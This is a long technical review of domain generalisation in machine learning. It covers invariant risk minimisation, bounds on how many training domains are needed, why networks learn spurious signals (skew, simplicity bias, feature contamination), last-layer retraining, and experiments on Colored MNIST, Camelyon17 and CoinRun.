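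More domains help worst-domain training because one domain from the bad half is enough. The chance that no training domain comes from that half is one in eight with three domains and about one in a thousand with ten. On Colored MNIST, worst-domain training produced a classifier that relied on colour. The theorem allows failure on a small share of new domains, so this result is consistent with it if reversed domains are a small share of the meta-distribution.

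The steady classifier still makes more errors overall, so the case for it is strongest when each domain is something like a hospital whose patients cannot go elsewhere.

### The IRM objective

Worst-domain training uses domain labels only to find the highest error. Invariant risk minimisation, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues tested on Colored MNIST, uses them to compare how features relate to the label in different domains. Its objective is

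$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\; \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{v} R_e(v \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e.$$

Here $\Phi$ turns an input into features, $w$ is a classifier that uses those features, and $R_e$ is the expected loss in training domain $e$. Without the constraint, this is pooled training. The constraint requires $w$ to be the best classifier for these features in each domain separately.

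On Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour should be 90% confident in one training domain and 80% confident in the other. No single confidence level is best in both, so IRM's constraint excludes colour. Shape is right 75% of the time in both domains, so one classifier based on shape is optimal in both. IRM therefore uses the difference between the domains, which pooling removes.

The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving another optimisation problem in every domain for each candidate $\Phi$. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

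$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_{e=1}^{E} \left[\, R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \right|^2 \,\right]$$

In this version, $\Phi$ outputs the prediction as a single number, and $w$ multiplies it. The gradient measures how much the loss in a domain would change if we made all the predictions there slightly stronger or weaker. It is zero when no small rescaling would reduce the loss. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A predictor based on colour would be overconfident in one domain or underconfident in the other, so the penalty would be above zero.

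### How many domains IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed the objective in a model with explicit stable and domain-specific features. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, with the same probabilities in every domain. The features then follow normal distributions centred on a multiple of the label:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y \mu_c,\, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y \mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e)$$

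The stable features $z_c$ have the same mean and variance in every domain, unlike the $d_e$ domain-specific features $z_e$, whose mean and variance can change. The learner sees only the input $x$, which mixes both kinds of features but from which they could in principle be recovered. Rosenfeld and colleagues again assume unlimited data from each training domain.

If $f$ and the features learned by IRM are linear, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only stable features when $E > d_e$, but its solution relies on domain-specific features when $E \le d_e$. In the second case, some predictor that uses no stable features has a lower training loss than the best stable predictor.

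A small example shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose two domain-specific features have equal noise, and their means for the label $+1$ are 3 and 1 in the first training domain and 1 and 3 in the second. Each feature's mean changes by a factor of three between the domains, so neither feature looks stable by itself. But their sum has a mean of 4 in both domains, so IRM does not rule it out. In a new domain with means of $-3$ and $-1$, the sum points to the wrong label. A third training domain with means of 1 and 1 would rule out the sum, because its mean there is only 2, and no other combination of the two features has the same non-zero mean in all three domains.

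In general, each training domain adds one equation that a falsely stable combination must satisfy, and the combination has $d_e$ adjustable weights. If there are no more equations than weights, such a combination usually exists. A domain that repeats an earlier one adds no new equation. For complex data such as images, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect $d_e$ to be much larger than the number of training domains.

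If $f$ and the predictor can be non-linear, the results are worse for IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can behave almost exactly like the best stable one on the training domains and be almost optimal under the penalised objective, yet fail elsewhere. On a domain whose mean is far enough from the training means, it makes the same predictions as a predictor trained on the pooled data for nearly every input. If the domain-specific features are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. The penalty can't prevent this because it depends only on predictions for training inputs. Avoiding the failure requires training domains that roughly cover the range of possible domains.

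This proves that a bad solution exists, but not that gradient descent would reach it rather than a predictor that uses stable features everywhere. Still, it means that a low value of the IRM objective is no evidence that a network will work on a distant domain. The same problem affects several related methods, including one that penalises differences in loss between the training domains.

### When the practical penalty goes wrong, and when it helps

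In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found another problem that occurs with only two features. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and compared pooled training with two versions of IRM. Full IRM enforces the original constraint. Linear IRM, the basis of the practical penalty, requires only that rescaling the predictions would not improve them.

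In one of their examples, shape is wrong 10% of the time in every domain. Colour is wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two training domains and 90% of the time in the test domain. The loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and a label of $+1$ or $-1$:

| | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
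| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Full IRM ignores colour, as intended. Linear IRM has a higher test loss than pooled training because its confidence depends even more on whether colour agrees with shape. All three trained predictors still choose the label that shape indicates, so each is right 90% of the time in the test domain, and relying on colour harms only confidence in this example.

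Kamath and colleagues show that linear IRM can fail in this way even with infinitely many training domains. In the two-bit example, the requirement that no rescaling would help gives one equation per domain, and every term in it is linear in the rate at which colour is wrong. A predictor that satisfies the equation at 20% and at 25% therefore satisfies it at every other rate, including the test domain's 90%, so further domains of this kind rule out no more predictors. Full IRM is stricter because it requires the right confidence for each combination of colour and shape separately, and the right confidence when the two conflict changes with the domain.

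Kamath and colleagues also find that IRM is very sensitive to sampling. A predictor that is exactly invariant under the true distributions may not be invariant in a finite sample from them, so a strict invariance constraint could exclude the predictor IRM is meant to find.

IRM does help in the original Colored MNIST problem, where shape, the stable signal, is weaker than colour in training. In the two-bit version, full and linear IRM both learn to follow shape and reach a test loss of 0.375, compared with 0.985 for pooled training, which is about twice the loss from always predicting 0. With one domain-specific feature (colour) and two training domains, this case is consistent with the threshold $E > d_e$, although the linear model doesn't strictly apply.

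Kamath and colleagues cite an argument by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues that IRM can outperform pooled training only when the inputs of different domains overlap significantly. Colored MNIST meets this condition, because a red 7 can occur in either training domain. The IRM constraint in effect compares the average label for the same feature values across domains. If the domains have no feature values in common, every set of features satisfies the constraint, and a network could recognise the domain from the input and treat each domain separately. Photographs, paintings and cartoons overlap very little, so IRM can exclude a domain-specific signal only if the network first learns features that the styles share.

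### If the new domain can be anything

The results of Wang and Dwork assume that new domains come from the same meta-distribution as the training domains. In the preprint *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) drop this assumption. Their motivating case is a diagnostic tool that well-funded medical centres develop and doctors then use in rural areas with little data of their own. They point out that no absolute guarantee is possible, since the rural population may differ markedly from all the training populations.

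These theorems give only a relative guarantee. The learner will do about as well on a new domain as the worst of the classifiers in its class whose error is within some limit on every training domain. Without further assumptions, the training data give no reason to prefer one of these classifiers to another for a new domain. On Colored MNIST with a limit of 25%, the rules based on colour and on shape both qualify, so the guarantee permits the colour rule's test error of 90%. The guarantee is useful only when the training domains have already eliminated the classifiers that would fail.

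This formulation also bounds the amount of labelled data needed. In the worst case, the learner needs about $E \cdot V$ examples in total, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the error limits. If its classifier may exceed the error limit on a share $\gamma$ of the training domains, the total drops to about $V/\gamma$. With 1,000 domains and $\gamma = 1\%$, this reduces the total tenfold. When domains are drawn from a meta-distribution, however, the number of training domains still has to grow with the domain shattering dimension, so the reduction is only in examples per domain. Labelled examples from the new domain don't reduce the worst-case requirement unless there are enough to train on that domain alone.

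Two unrefereed preprints also deal with the number of samples per domain. Zheng's *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) derives a requirement that falls as domains are added but never below a fixed minimum. The proof assumes that one pooled classifier fits the training data at least as well as separate classifiers for each domain, which is false if two domains give the same inputs opposite labels. The paper's bound on new domains contains a divergence from the test domain that nobody can measure without data from that domain. A bound in Zheng's *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) also contains such a divergence.

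### From the theorems to real networks

The lower bounds apply to the worst possible meta-distribution, and real ones may be much easier. In the blood-cell study by Blanchard, Lee and Scott, for example, pooling worked well with only ten training patients. This is consistent with the theorems, because patients' cells may vary in only a few ways, which would make a small domain shattering dimension plausible.

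The guarantees for new domains depend on random sampling of domains, which is rare in practice. The four styles in PACS, for example, are not a random sample of styles. Hospitals that share their records are often large research centres, while those that would gain most from a model may be small and remote. If the new domains come from a different meta-distribution than the training domains, the upper bounds of Dwork, Hu and Shao don't apply, even with thousands of training domains.

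The bounds are also far too loose to give usable numbers for deep networks. If only the last layer of a ResNet-50 is trained on a two-class task, that layer is a linear classifier on 2,048 features, so its VC dimension is 2,049. The condition $E \ge V$ in Wang and colleagues' theorem would then require at least 2,049 training domains, and training the whole network would raise the requirement much further. They count at most six domains in any DomainBed dataset and fewer than 350 in seven of the ten WILDS datasets.

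The domain shattering dimension could be much smaller than these figures suggest, because it also depends on how similar the domains are. But Dwork, Hu and Shao note that it is generally difficult to compute. For a particular network and population of hospitals, we don't know whether the dimension is closer to 5 or 5,000.

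## Laboratory experiments on which signals networks learn

The failure on Colored MNIST depends on the stable signal being weak, so it can't explain why a network would rely on grass to recognise a cow when the cow's outline is enough. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied this problem with tasks that should be easy. In these tasks, a straight boundary based on the stable signal classifies every example correctly, while the domain-specific signal is sometimes wrong. Classifiers still relied on the domain-specific signal. Nagarajan et al. attribute this to two imbalances in the training data, geometric skew and statistical skew.

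### Geometric skew: a few examples are easier to fit than many

Suppose a linear classifier must tell cows from camels, and most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. It computes the score $w_s x_s + w_b x_b$, where $x_s$ describes the animal's shape and $x_b$ is the background, $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. A positive score means "cow". Many such classifiers may fit the training data perfectly. In the linear case, gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains most networks, approaches the max-margin classifier if it runs long enough. Among the classifiers that give every cow a score of at least $1$ and every camel a score of at most $-1$, this is the one whose weights have the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares).

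If $x_s$ is $+1$ for every cow and $-1$ for every camel, the max-margin classifier gives the background no weight, even if 99% of the animals appear against the expected one. So a correlation between background and label is not enough to cause the failure.

The result changes if some animals are hard to recognise. Suppose a hard cow has a shape value of 0.1. Thousands of cows on grass will include some hard ones, but the few cows on sand may all be easy, with a shape value of 1. (The camels mirror the cows.) A classifier that uses only shape then needs a weight of 10 to give the hard cows a score of 1. With weights of 1.82 on shape and 0.82 on background, the hard cows on grass and the easy cows on sand all score 1, and the norm is 1.99 instead of 10. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the background. It gets every training image right, but a hard cow on sand scores $0.18 - 0.82 = -0.64$,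 so the classifier labels it a camel.

Geometric skew is the difference between the norm needed to fit all the examples by shape alone and the smaller norm needed to fit only the minority, the animals on the unexpected background. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm grows with the number of examples, both for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder images. If $\kappa$ is the norm for the minority divided by the norm for all examples, the weight on the background satisfies

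$$1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa} \;\le\; w_b \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa} - 1.$$

The upper bound has a short proof. The background lowers the scores of the minority examples, so shape must give them a score of at least $1 + w_b$, which takes a norm of at least $1 + w_b$ times the minority's norm. The classifier's total norm can't exceed the norm for all examples, because the classifier that uses only shape is also available. Dividing the norm for all examples by the minority's norm gives the bound. With $\kappa = 0.04$, the lower bound on the background's weight is 0.6, so reversing the background lowers an example's score from 1 to $-0.2$ or less and changes the classifier's answer.

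Nagarajan and colleagues trained a max-margin linear classifier to predict obesity from people's measurements and habits. It made no errors on the test data and gave almost no weight to whether a person used public transport. They then drew a biased training sample, in which public transport matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for 10. The other features were still enough to predict the label, but the new classifier was right for 99.5% of test cases where public transport matched the label and 57.2% where it didn't.

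### Statistical skew: what gradient descent learns early

When every cow has the same shape value, the max-margin classifier ignores the background, but gradient descent can take extremely long to reach it. At the start of training, all examples have the same loss and change the weights equally. If 90% of the animals stand on the expected background, 90% of the examples raise the background weight and 10% lower it, so it initially grows 80% as fast as the shape weight. Later updates could correct this, but they are small because the loss on every example is small by then.

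For this simple case and an exponential loss, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the equations exactly:

$$w_s + w_b = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_s - w_b = \ln\big(1 + 2(1-p)t\big)$$

Here $p$ is the share of animals on the expected background and $t$ is the training time, roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With $p = 0.9$, the weight on the background relative to the weight on shape is:

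| Training time $t$ | $w_b / w_s$ |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 |

At a learning rate of 0.001, reaching $t = 100$ takes 100,000 steps. The weight on the background rises towards 1.1, and its share shrinks only because the weight on shape keeps growing. At a ratio of 0.26, the classifier still recognises a cow on sand, but a background signal four times as strong as in training would outweigh the shape.

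Real training sets usually have both skews, so Nagarajan and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the statistical one. They made two copies of each of 30,000 MNIST digits and added a second colour channel to every copy, with its pixels either all on or all off. The channel matched the class in one copy and contradicted it in the other, so it carried no information about the label. These 60,000 images were the control set. They then duplicated the images with a matching channel until those outnumbered the rest ten to one, which gave a set of 330,000 images. Duplicates don't change which classifiers fit the data or how large their weights must be, so the larger set has a statistical skew but no geometric one.

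The network trained on the duplicated set was less accurate than the control network when they changed the strength of the channel or reversed its relation to the label. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, using coloured lines as the domain-specific signal. They used 5,000 photographs to build a control set of 50,000 images and a duplicated set of 455,000, again with a ratio of ten to one. Duplication again made the network less robust. They report these accuracies only as curves. The control network also lost some accuracy in one of the CIFAR-10 tests, though its training set had neither skew, so they suspect that neural networks have other causes of failure.

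Sampling the minority images more often removes statistical skew, but it requires knowing which images those are. It doesn't reduce geometric skew, because duplicating images of cows on sand doesn't make them harder to classify by shape. A new training domain could reduce both skews if it contained many cows on sand, including hard ones. A domain with more cows on grass could make the geometric skew worse, because it would raise the norm needed to fit all the images by shape.

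### A preference for simple signals

In photographs, the outline of an animal is probably harder to learn than a patch of green. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested which signal networks learn when two signals predict the label but one needs a more complicated boundary. They define a signal's complexity as the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify examples as accurately as that signal allows.

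In one test, Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph into a single image. One class had a zero with a car, and the other had a one with a truck. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy after training on 50,000 such images. Shuffling the photographs at random among the test images had no effect on the predictions. When they shuffled the digits instead, the predictions were unrelated to the label. So the networks used only the digits, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%.

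The preference can persist even when the simple signal is less accurate. In an artificial task, Shah and colleagues combined one simple signal, which allows at most 95% accuracy, with several complex signals that each allow 100%. For each complex signal, the two classes alternate in seven bands along a line. Networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and about 50% when the researchers shuffled the simple signal. The same networks reached 100% when trained on data without the simple signal. An extensive search over learning rates and other training settings didn't stop the networks from relying on the simple signal.

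Unlike on Colored MNIST, the best rule for the training data here uses the complex signals, but gradient descent doesn't find it. The networks relied on the simple signal even though it was wrong for one training example in twenty. They scored at least 98.4% on the training examples, so they had presumably memorised many of those for which the simple signal was wrong. A few counterexamples from a new domain may therefore not stop a network from relying on a simple signal.

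Shah and colleagues hypothesise that domain-specific signals in real data tend to be simple. Texture and background colour fit this description, but the experiments don't test the hypothesis.

### Learning a background that has nothing to do with the label

A network can fail on a new domain even if the background has no visible relation to the label. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted pictures of cats and dogs blue or green at random, with only about 0.1% of the training images green. A ResNet's accuracy fell by 20% or more when all the test images were green, but the drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were green. The researchers attribute the drop to a hidden correlation: the difference between the blue and green channels is a copy of the picture, which a classifier can use, and its sign reverses when the tint changes.

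Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Contamination* that networks can learn a background even when it has no correlation with the label. The proof is about networks of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A training example changes a unit's weights only if the unit's output for that example is above zero.

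During training, many units come to respond almost only to one class, such as cows. Each cow image then increases the unit's weights on everything in the image, including a fence that is equally common behind camels. Camel images would lower the weight on the fence, but the unit's output for them is zero, so they don't change its weights. In a network without ReLU units, where every output is a weighted sum, both classes change the weights and their effects on the fence's weight cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that such linear networks don't build up weight on features that are equally common in both classes.

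Relying on a background feature such as a fence does no harm until that feature changes. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on both the cow's shape and the background, and each has a value of 0.5 in training, so the unit outputs 1. If the background value in a new domain is $-0.6$, the sum is $-0.1$ and the unit outputs zero, so it passes on no information about the cow. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss on the training distribution can approach zero while the loss on such a domain stays high. Their theorem covers two-layer networks trained on two classes, with background values that are positive in training and negative in the new domain.

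Comparing how the background relates to the label across training domains, as IRM does, would not reveal this problem, because the two are unrelated in every one. Using training domains with both positive and negative background values would probably help, since their effects on the weights would tend to cancel.

In experiments with deep networks, Zhang and colleagues also trained student networks to reproduce the features of teachers, which were CLIP and other pretrained networks that do well on new domains. Each student had the same design as its teacher. Across six teachers and eight datasets, the students performed nearly as well as their teachers on images like those in training but much worse on shifted ones. On the five datasets based on ImageNet, copying the features closed only about half of the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the teachers. It closed less of the gap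 on wildlife photographs and on DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles.

They argue that domain-specific correlations can't account for the rest of the gap, since the student's features should contain the same correlations as the teacher's. But the student learned to match its teacher only on the training images. It could differ from the teacher on other images because the training images were too few or too similar, even without contamination. The experiment is good evidence that having the right features as a training target isn't enough to close the gap, but weaker evidence about why.

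### How easily networks recognise the source of an image

If networks learn details unrelated to the label, their features may also reveal the source of an image. Torralba and Efros proposed a test of this kind in 2011, called "Name That Dataset", in which they trained a classifier to tell which of several datasets an image came from. According to *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024), the classifier was highly accurate even with the hand-designed image features of the time. Torralba and Efros also found that models trained on one dataset did poorly on others.

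Liu and He repeated the test with six large image collections used for pretraining, taking a million training images from each. A modern network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images from YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (images from across the internet) and DataComp (images from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages), compared with 33.3% for guessing. With all six collections, accuracy was 69.2%, compared with about 17% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4% on the first three.

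Of the 20 possible sets of three collections, 16 gave an accuracy above 80%. The other four gave 62.8% to 72.1%, and they are the only ones that contain both DataComp and LAION, which both come from Common Crawl. The network apparently detected how people had gathered the images. As a check, Liu and He divided a single collection at random into artificial "datasets". The network could then only memorise individual images, and the task soon became too hard as they added more images.

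Training a network to name datasets shows that the differences between them are detectable, but not that a network trained to recognise cows would use them. Another of their experiments comes closer to testing this. They trained a network on the combined images without labels, kept its features fixed, and fitted a linear classifier to name the dataset, which reached 78% accuracy. The features therefore contained a good deal of information about the source, although the network had not been trained to identify it.

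High accuracy doesn't show what the network detects. It may be detecting that one collection has more pictures of furniture, or that its images are sharper. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) follows up on Liu and He by trying to identify the exact forms of bias, including differences in which objects and concepts the datasets cover. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists applications of the test to brain scans from 15 public datasets, driving scenes, licence plates and text, and re-examines dataset bias by clustering images according to their meaning. Networks can also recognise the hospital that a medical image came from.

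### Features or final classifier?

Most image networks consist of many layers that turn an image into features, followed by a last layer, a linear classifier that turns the features into a label. The fault on an unseen domain could be in either part. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separate the two by fitting new last layers to a trained network's features, using labelled data from the unseen domains for diagnosis. They measure four error rates. Each component of the final error is the increase from one rate to the next, as in this made-up example:

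| Last layer | Tested on | Error | Increase | What the increase measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training domains | 2% | 2 | Failure to fit the training domains |
| Refitted to the unseen domains | Unseen domains | 5% | 3 | Features that don't separate the classes there |
| Refitted to all domains together | Unseen domains | 9% | 4 | Classes in different places in different domains |
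| Original | Unseen domains | 25% | 16 | Choice of the wrong classifier |

In this example, most of the error comes from the last layer. A classifier using the same features could reach 9% error on the unseen domains, but training on the available data didn't produce it.

Galstyan and colleagues found two patterns of failure, one of them on their own version of Colored MNIST, which has five domains with new random colours for the digits in each. All the training methods they tried made the features of the training domains indistinguishable, but the features of unseen domains remained easy to tell apart from these. The classes were still separable within each domain, so the features had kept the necessary information. But the error on unseen domains was usually above 80%, because the classes were in different places in feature space or the last layer was wrong. The exception was a method that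 penalises any dependence of the features on the domain. With the penalty at the right strength, it made the features of all domains alike and reached a test error of 9%.

The other pattern appeared on Camelyon17, a set of 450,000 image patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, used to train networks to detect tumours. During training, the features of the different hospitals became harder to tell apart, even for hospitals outside the training data. But the features also became worse at separating tumour from healthy tissue at the unseen hospitals, and this became the largest part of the error in the better models. Both changes also occurred in ordinary pooled training. In the colour task, by contrast, making domains look alike had helped.

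Galstyan and colleagues then took a ResNet-50 that others had pretrained on ImageNet without labels, kept its features fixed, and trained only the last layer on the three training hospitals. They report the error on two unseen hospitals, one of which they used to choose training settings:

| Network and training method | Hospital used for choosing settings | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network from scratch, pooled | 16.4% | 28.7% |
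| Last layer only, pooled | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| Last layer only, pooled, no weight decay | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| Last layer only, worst-domain | 14.0% | 7.8% |
| Last layer only, IRM | 14.7% | 8.1% |

The error at the test hospital fell by about three quarters, and worst-domain training and IRM didn't improve on pooling. However, the two networks have different designs and only one was pretrained, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from fixing the features. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest weight decay, a penalty on large weights, as a cure for statistical skew because it speeds up the approach to the max-margin classifier, but pooled training on these features did better without it.

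Two other papers from 2022 argue that the last layer often causes poor accuracy on unseen domains. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, argue that training on pooled domains may already learn good enough features and that fitting a robust predictor to them is harder. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, keep a trained network's features and retrain only its last layer on a small set of images in which the domain-specific signal no longer predicts the label.

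The cows and camels example shows why the repair needs such images. Refitting the last layer to the original images would produce the same weights, 1.82 on shape and 0.82 on background. If the new images include hard cows on both grass and sand, any weight on the background that helps one group hurts the other. The max-margin classifier then has a weight of 10 on shape and none on background. A developer who knows that grass is the problem can collect such images, but a developer with data from three hospitals can't do the equivalent without knowing what will change at the fourth.

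Retraining the last layer also can't recover information that the features lack. In the small network for which Shah and colleagues prove simplicity bias, the weights on the complex signal barely change from their random starting values, so a new last layer would receive little information about that signal. Contamination would limit retraining too, because a unit that outputs zero in the new domain passes on nothing about the cow, whatever weight the last layer gives it.

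### From planted signals to real data

In a constructed task, researchers can change one signal without changing anything else. If shuffling the digits ruins a network's predictions but shuffling the photographs has no effect, the network must be relying on the digits. However, the researchers also chose how often each signal would match the label and how hard it would be to learn. In the duplication experiments, a ratio of ten to one was enough to make networks less robust, but those experiments didn't measure how common such ratios are in hospital records or street scenes.

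Real datasets are hard to study in the same way because nobody has a list of the signals in them. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that a feature has no general and rigorous definition, which is why earlier work on simplicity bias relied on partly artificial images. Nagarajan and colleagues write that for datasets like PACS it isn't clear what the domain-specific signal is. When a network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons mislabels a sketch of a horse, any of these mechanisms could be responsible, and we can't yet say how much of the error each one causes.

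## Experiments that vary the number and variety of training domains

Researchers cannot list the signals in a real dataset, but they can add training domains and test whether accuracy on an unseen one improves. Adding clip art to a training set of photographs, paintings and cartoons increases both the number of domains and the total number of images. It may also increase the variety of the data, depending on how much the clip art differs from the cartoons. To find out which of these three changes affects accuracy, researchers have to vary one and hold the other two fixed, and only some studies do this.

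### From 4 to 192 domains of coloured digits

Wang and colleagues, who proved the lower bound on the number of domains, also ran experiments with up to 192 of them. They used Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, in which a single number (the share of wrong colours or the angle of rotation) defines a domain, so they could generate as many as they liked. They had no such way to make new domains for PACS. They compared nine training methods, all with default settings. Three of them gave these average accuracies on Colored MNIST:

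| Training domains | Pooled training | Worst-domain training | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 67.1% | 55.0% |
| 6 | 71.4% | 71.6% | 59.1% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 72.2% | 66.9% |
| 20 | 73.1% | 73.2% | 69.6% |
| 48 | 73.9% | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 72.9% |

Accuracy in this test domain is limited to 75%, because colour is random and the flipped labels prevent a classifier that uses shape from doing better. The gains from adding domains shrink quickly. Going from 4 domains to 6 raises the accuracy of pooled training by 4.4 points, while going from 96 to 192 raises it by 0.1, although Wang and colleagues describe accuracy as proportional to the number of domains. Accuracy also rose with the number of domains for most methods on Rotated MNIST.

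These results are much better than those on the original Colored MNIST mainly because the test domain lies between training domains, so the network has to interpolate. Wang and colleagues drew the share of wrong colours in each training domain at random between 0 and 100%, and tested at 50%. With 4 training domains, the nearest one is on average 10 percentage points from the test domain, and with 192 it is about a quarter of a point away. The original benchmark requires extrapolation, since the training domains are at 10% and 20% and the test domain is at 90%.

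The wide range also changes which rule is best on the pooled images. Colour is more accurate than shape only if the average share of wrong colours is below 25% or above 75% (above 75%, the rule would choose the opposite of what colour suggests). This happens 25% of the time with two random domains, 8% with four and about 1% with eight, so a few domains are usually enough to make shape the better rule. If every domain had 10% to 20% wrong colours, colour would remain the better rule regardless of the number of domains.

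Adding domains also added data. Each domain had 7,000 images, so the total rose from 28,000 with 4 domains to about 1.3 million with 192. MNIST has only 70,000 digits, so many of these images must show the same digits in different colours. Wang and colleagues also varied the number of images per domain from 1,000 to 20,000. Accuracy still rose with the number of domains, though erratically at 1,000 images per domain, which they ran only once. But for each number of images per domain, the total grew with the number of domains, so these results don't separate the effect of more domains from that of more data.

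### Two domains that differ more

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that the size of the differences between training domains matters more than their number. They measure the difference between two domains by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. Their main theorem concerns $E$ training domains whose pairwise divergences are all at most $\alpha$. It states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of these domains in which a learned predictor departs from the correct labelling rule is at most

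$$1 - \frac{\alpha + \ln 2}{\ln(E-1)} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2E}}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ lowers this bound, which they take as proof that larger differences help. But $\alpha$ is only an upper limit on the divergences, so identical domains satisfy the condition for any $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ takes the largest value the theorem allows, $\ln\frac{E-1}{2}$, the first two terms cancel and the bound approaches zero as $E$ grows. The theorem would then guarantee that any predictor, even one that is always wrong, succeeds on identical domains. The error arises because the proof uses Fano's lemma, which gives a lower bound on the average error, as if it gave an upper bound.

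Their experiment stands apart from the theorem, which doesn't cover two domains anyway. They trained networks on two pairs of Colored MNIST domains, with 2,998 images in every domain, so the number of domains and the amount of data stayed fixed. The share of wrong colours was 10% and 20% in one pair and 10% and 50% in the other:

| Training method | Tested at | Trained at 10% and 20% | Trained at 10% and 50% |
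|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 90% | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| IRM | 90% | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| Pooled training | 10% | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| Pooled training on grey images | 90% | 64.5% | 64.5% |

The pair of domains that differed more gave much better accuracy on the reversed domain, but somewhat lower accuracy where colour was reliable. Zheng and Teng then widened the difference between the two domains in ten steps, from 10 to 55 percentage points. Accuracy on the reversed domain rose from 28% to 56%, with one small drop.

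But each increase in the difference between the domains also made colour less reliable on average. Colour agrees with the label for 85% of the pooled images in the first pair and 70% in the second, which is below the 75% for shape. This drop alone changes the best pooled rule. Pooled training has no domain labels, so apart from chance it would learn the same predictor from two domains with 30% wrong colours each as from domains with 10% and 50%. The difference between the domains could matter for IRM, which compares them, but this experiment can't separate its effect from that of the lower average.

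Even with the more different pair, the networks were far from the best pooled rule, which would score 75% in every domain. When Zheng and Teng swapped the colours of the test images from the reversed domain, pooled training's accuracy rose from 49.5% to 76.7%, so the network still relied heavily on colour. A few thousand images may be too few to learn shape well, since the network trained on grey images reached only 64.5%.

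In a regression problem, the learned weights were closer to the correct ones with 30 training domains than with 3. Each domain had 10,000 samples and the added domains had larger variances, so the number of domains, the range of variances and the total amount of data increased together.

### More game levels for the same amount of practice

Computer games make it easier to hold the amount of data fixed. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The experimenter can decide how long the agent plays and on how many levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a game in which a character must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. A generator produces each level from a random number. If we treat every level as a small domain, the generator serves as the meta-distribution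 and samples domains at random, as the theorems assume.

All agents trained for 256 million time steps, whatever the number of levels. They then played new levels from the same generator:

| Training levels | Smaller network, new levels | Larger network, new levels | Larger network, training levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8% | 66.6% | 99.4% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 80.3% | 99.2% |
| 1,000 | 72.5% | 84.8% | 97.7% |
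| 2,000 | 75.6% | 90.9% | 97.8% |
| 4,000 | 78.4% | 95.9% | 97.7% |
| 16,000 | 87.6% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| Unlimited | 90.0% | 98.3% | 98.1% |

All the agents had the same total amount of practice. With unlimited levels, an agent played about two million different ones, while an agent with 100 levels played each of them roughly 20,000 times. The agent with 100 levels learned to solve them almost perfectly but failed a third of new ones. The improvement down the table therefore comes from spreading practice over more levels. A larger network also helped, doing slightly better with 2,000 levels than the smaller one did with an unlimited supply.

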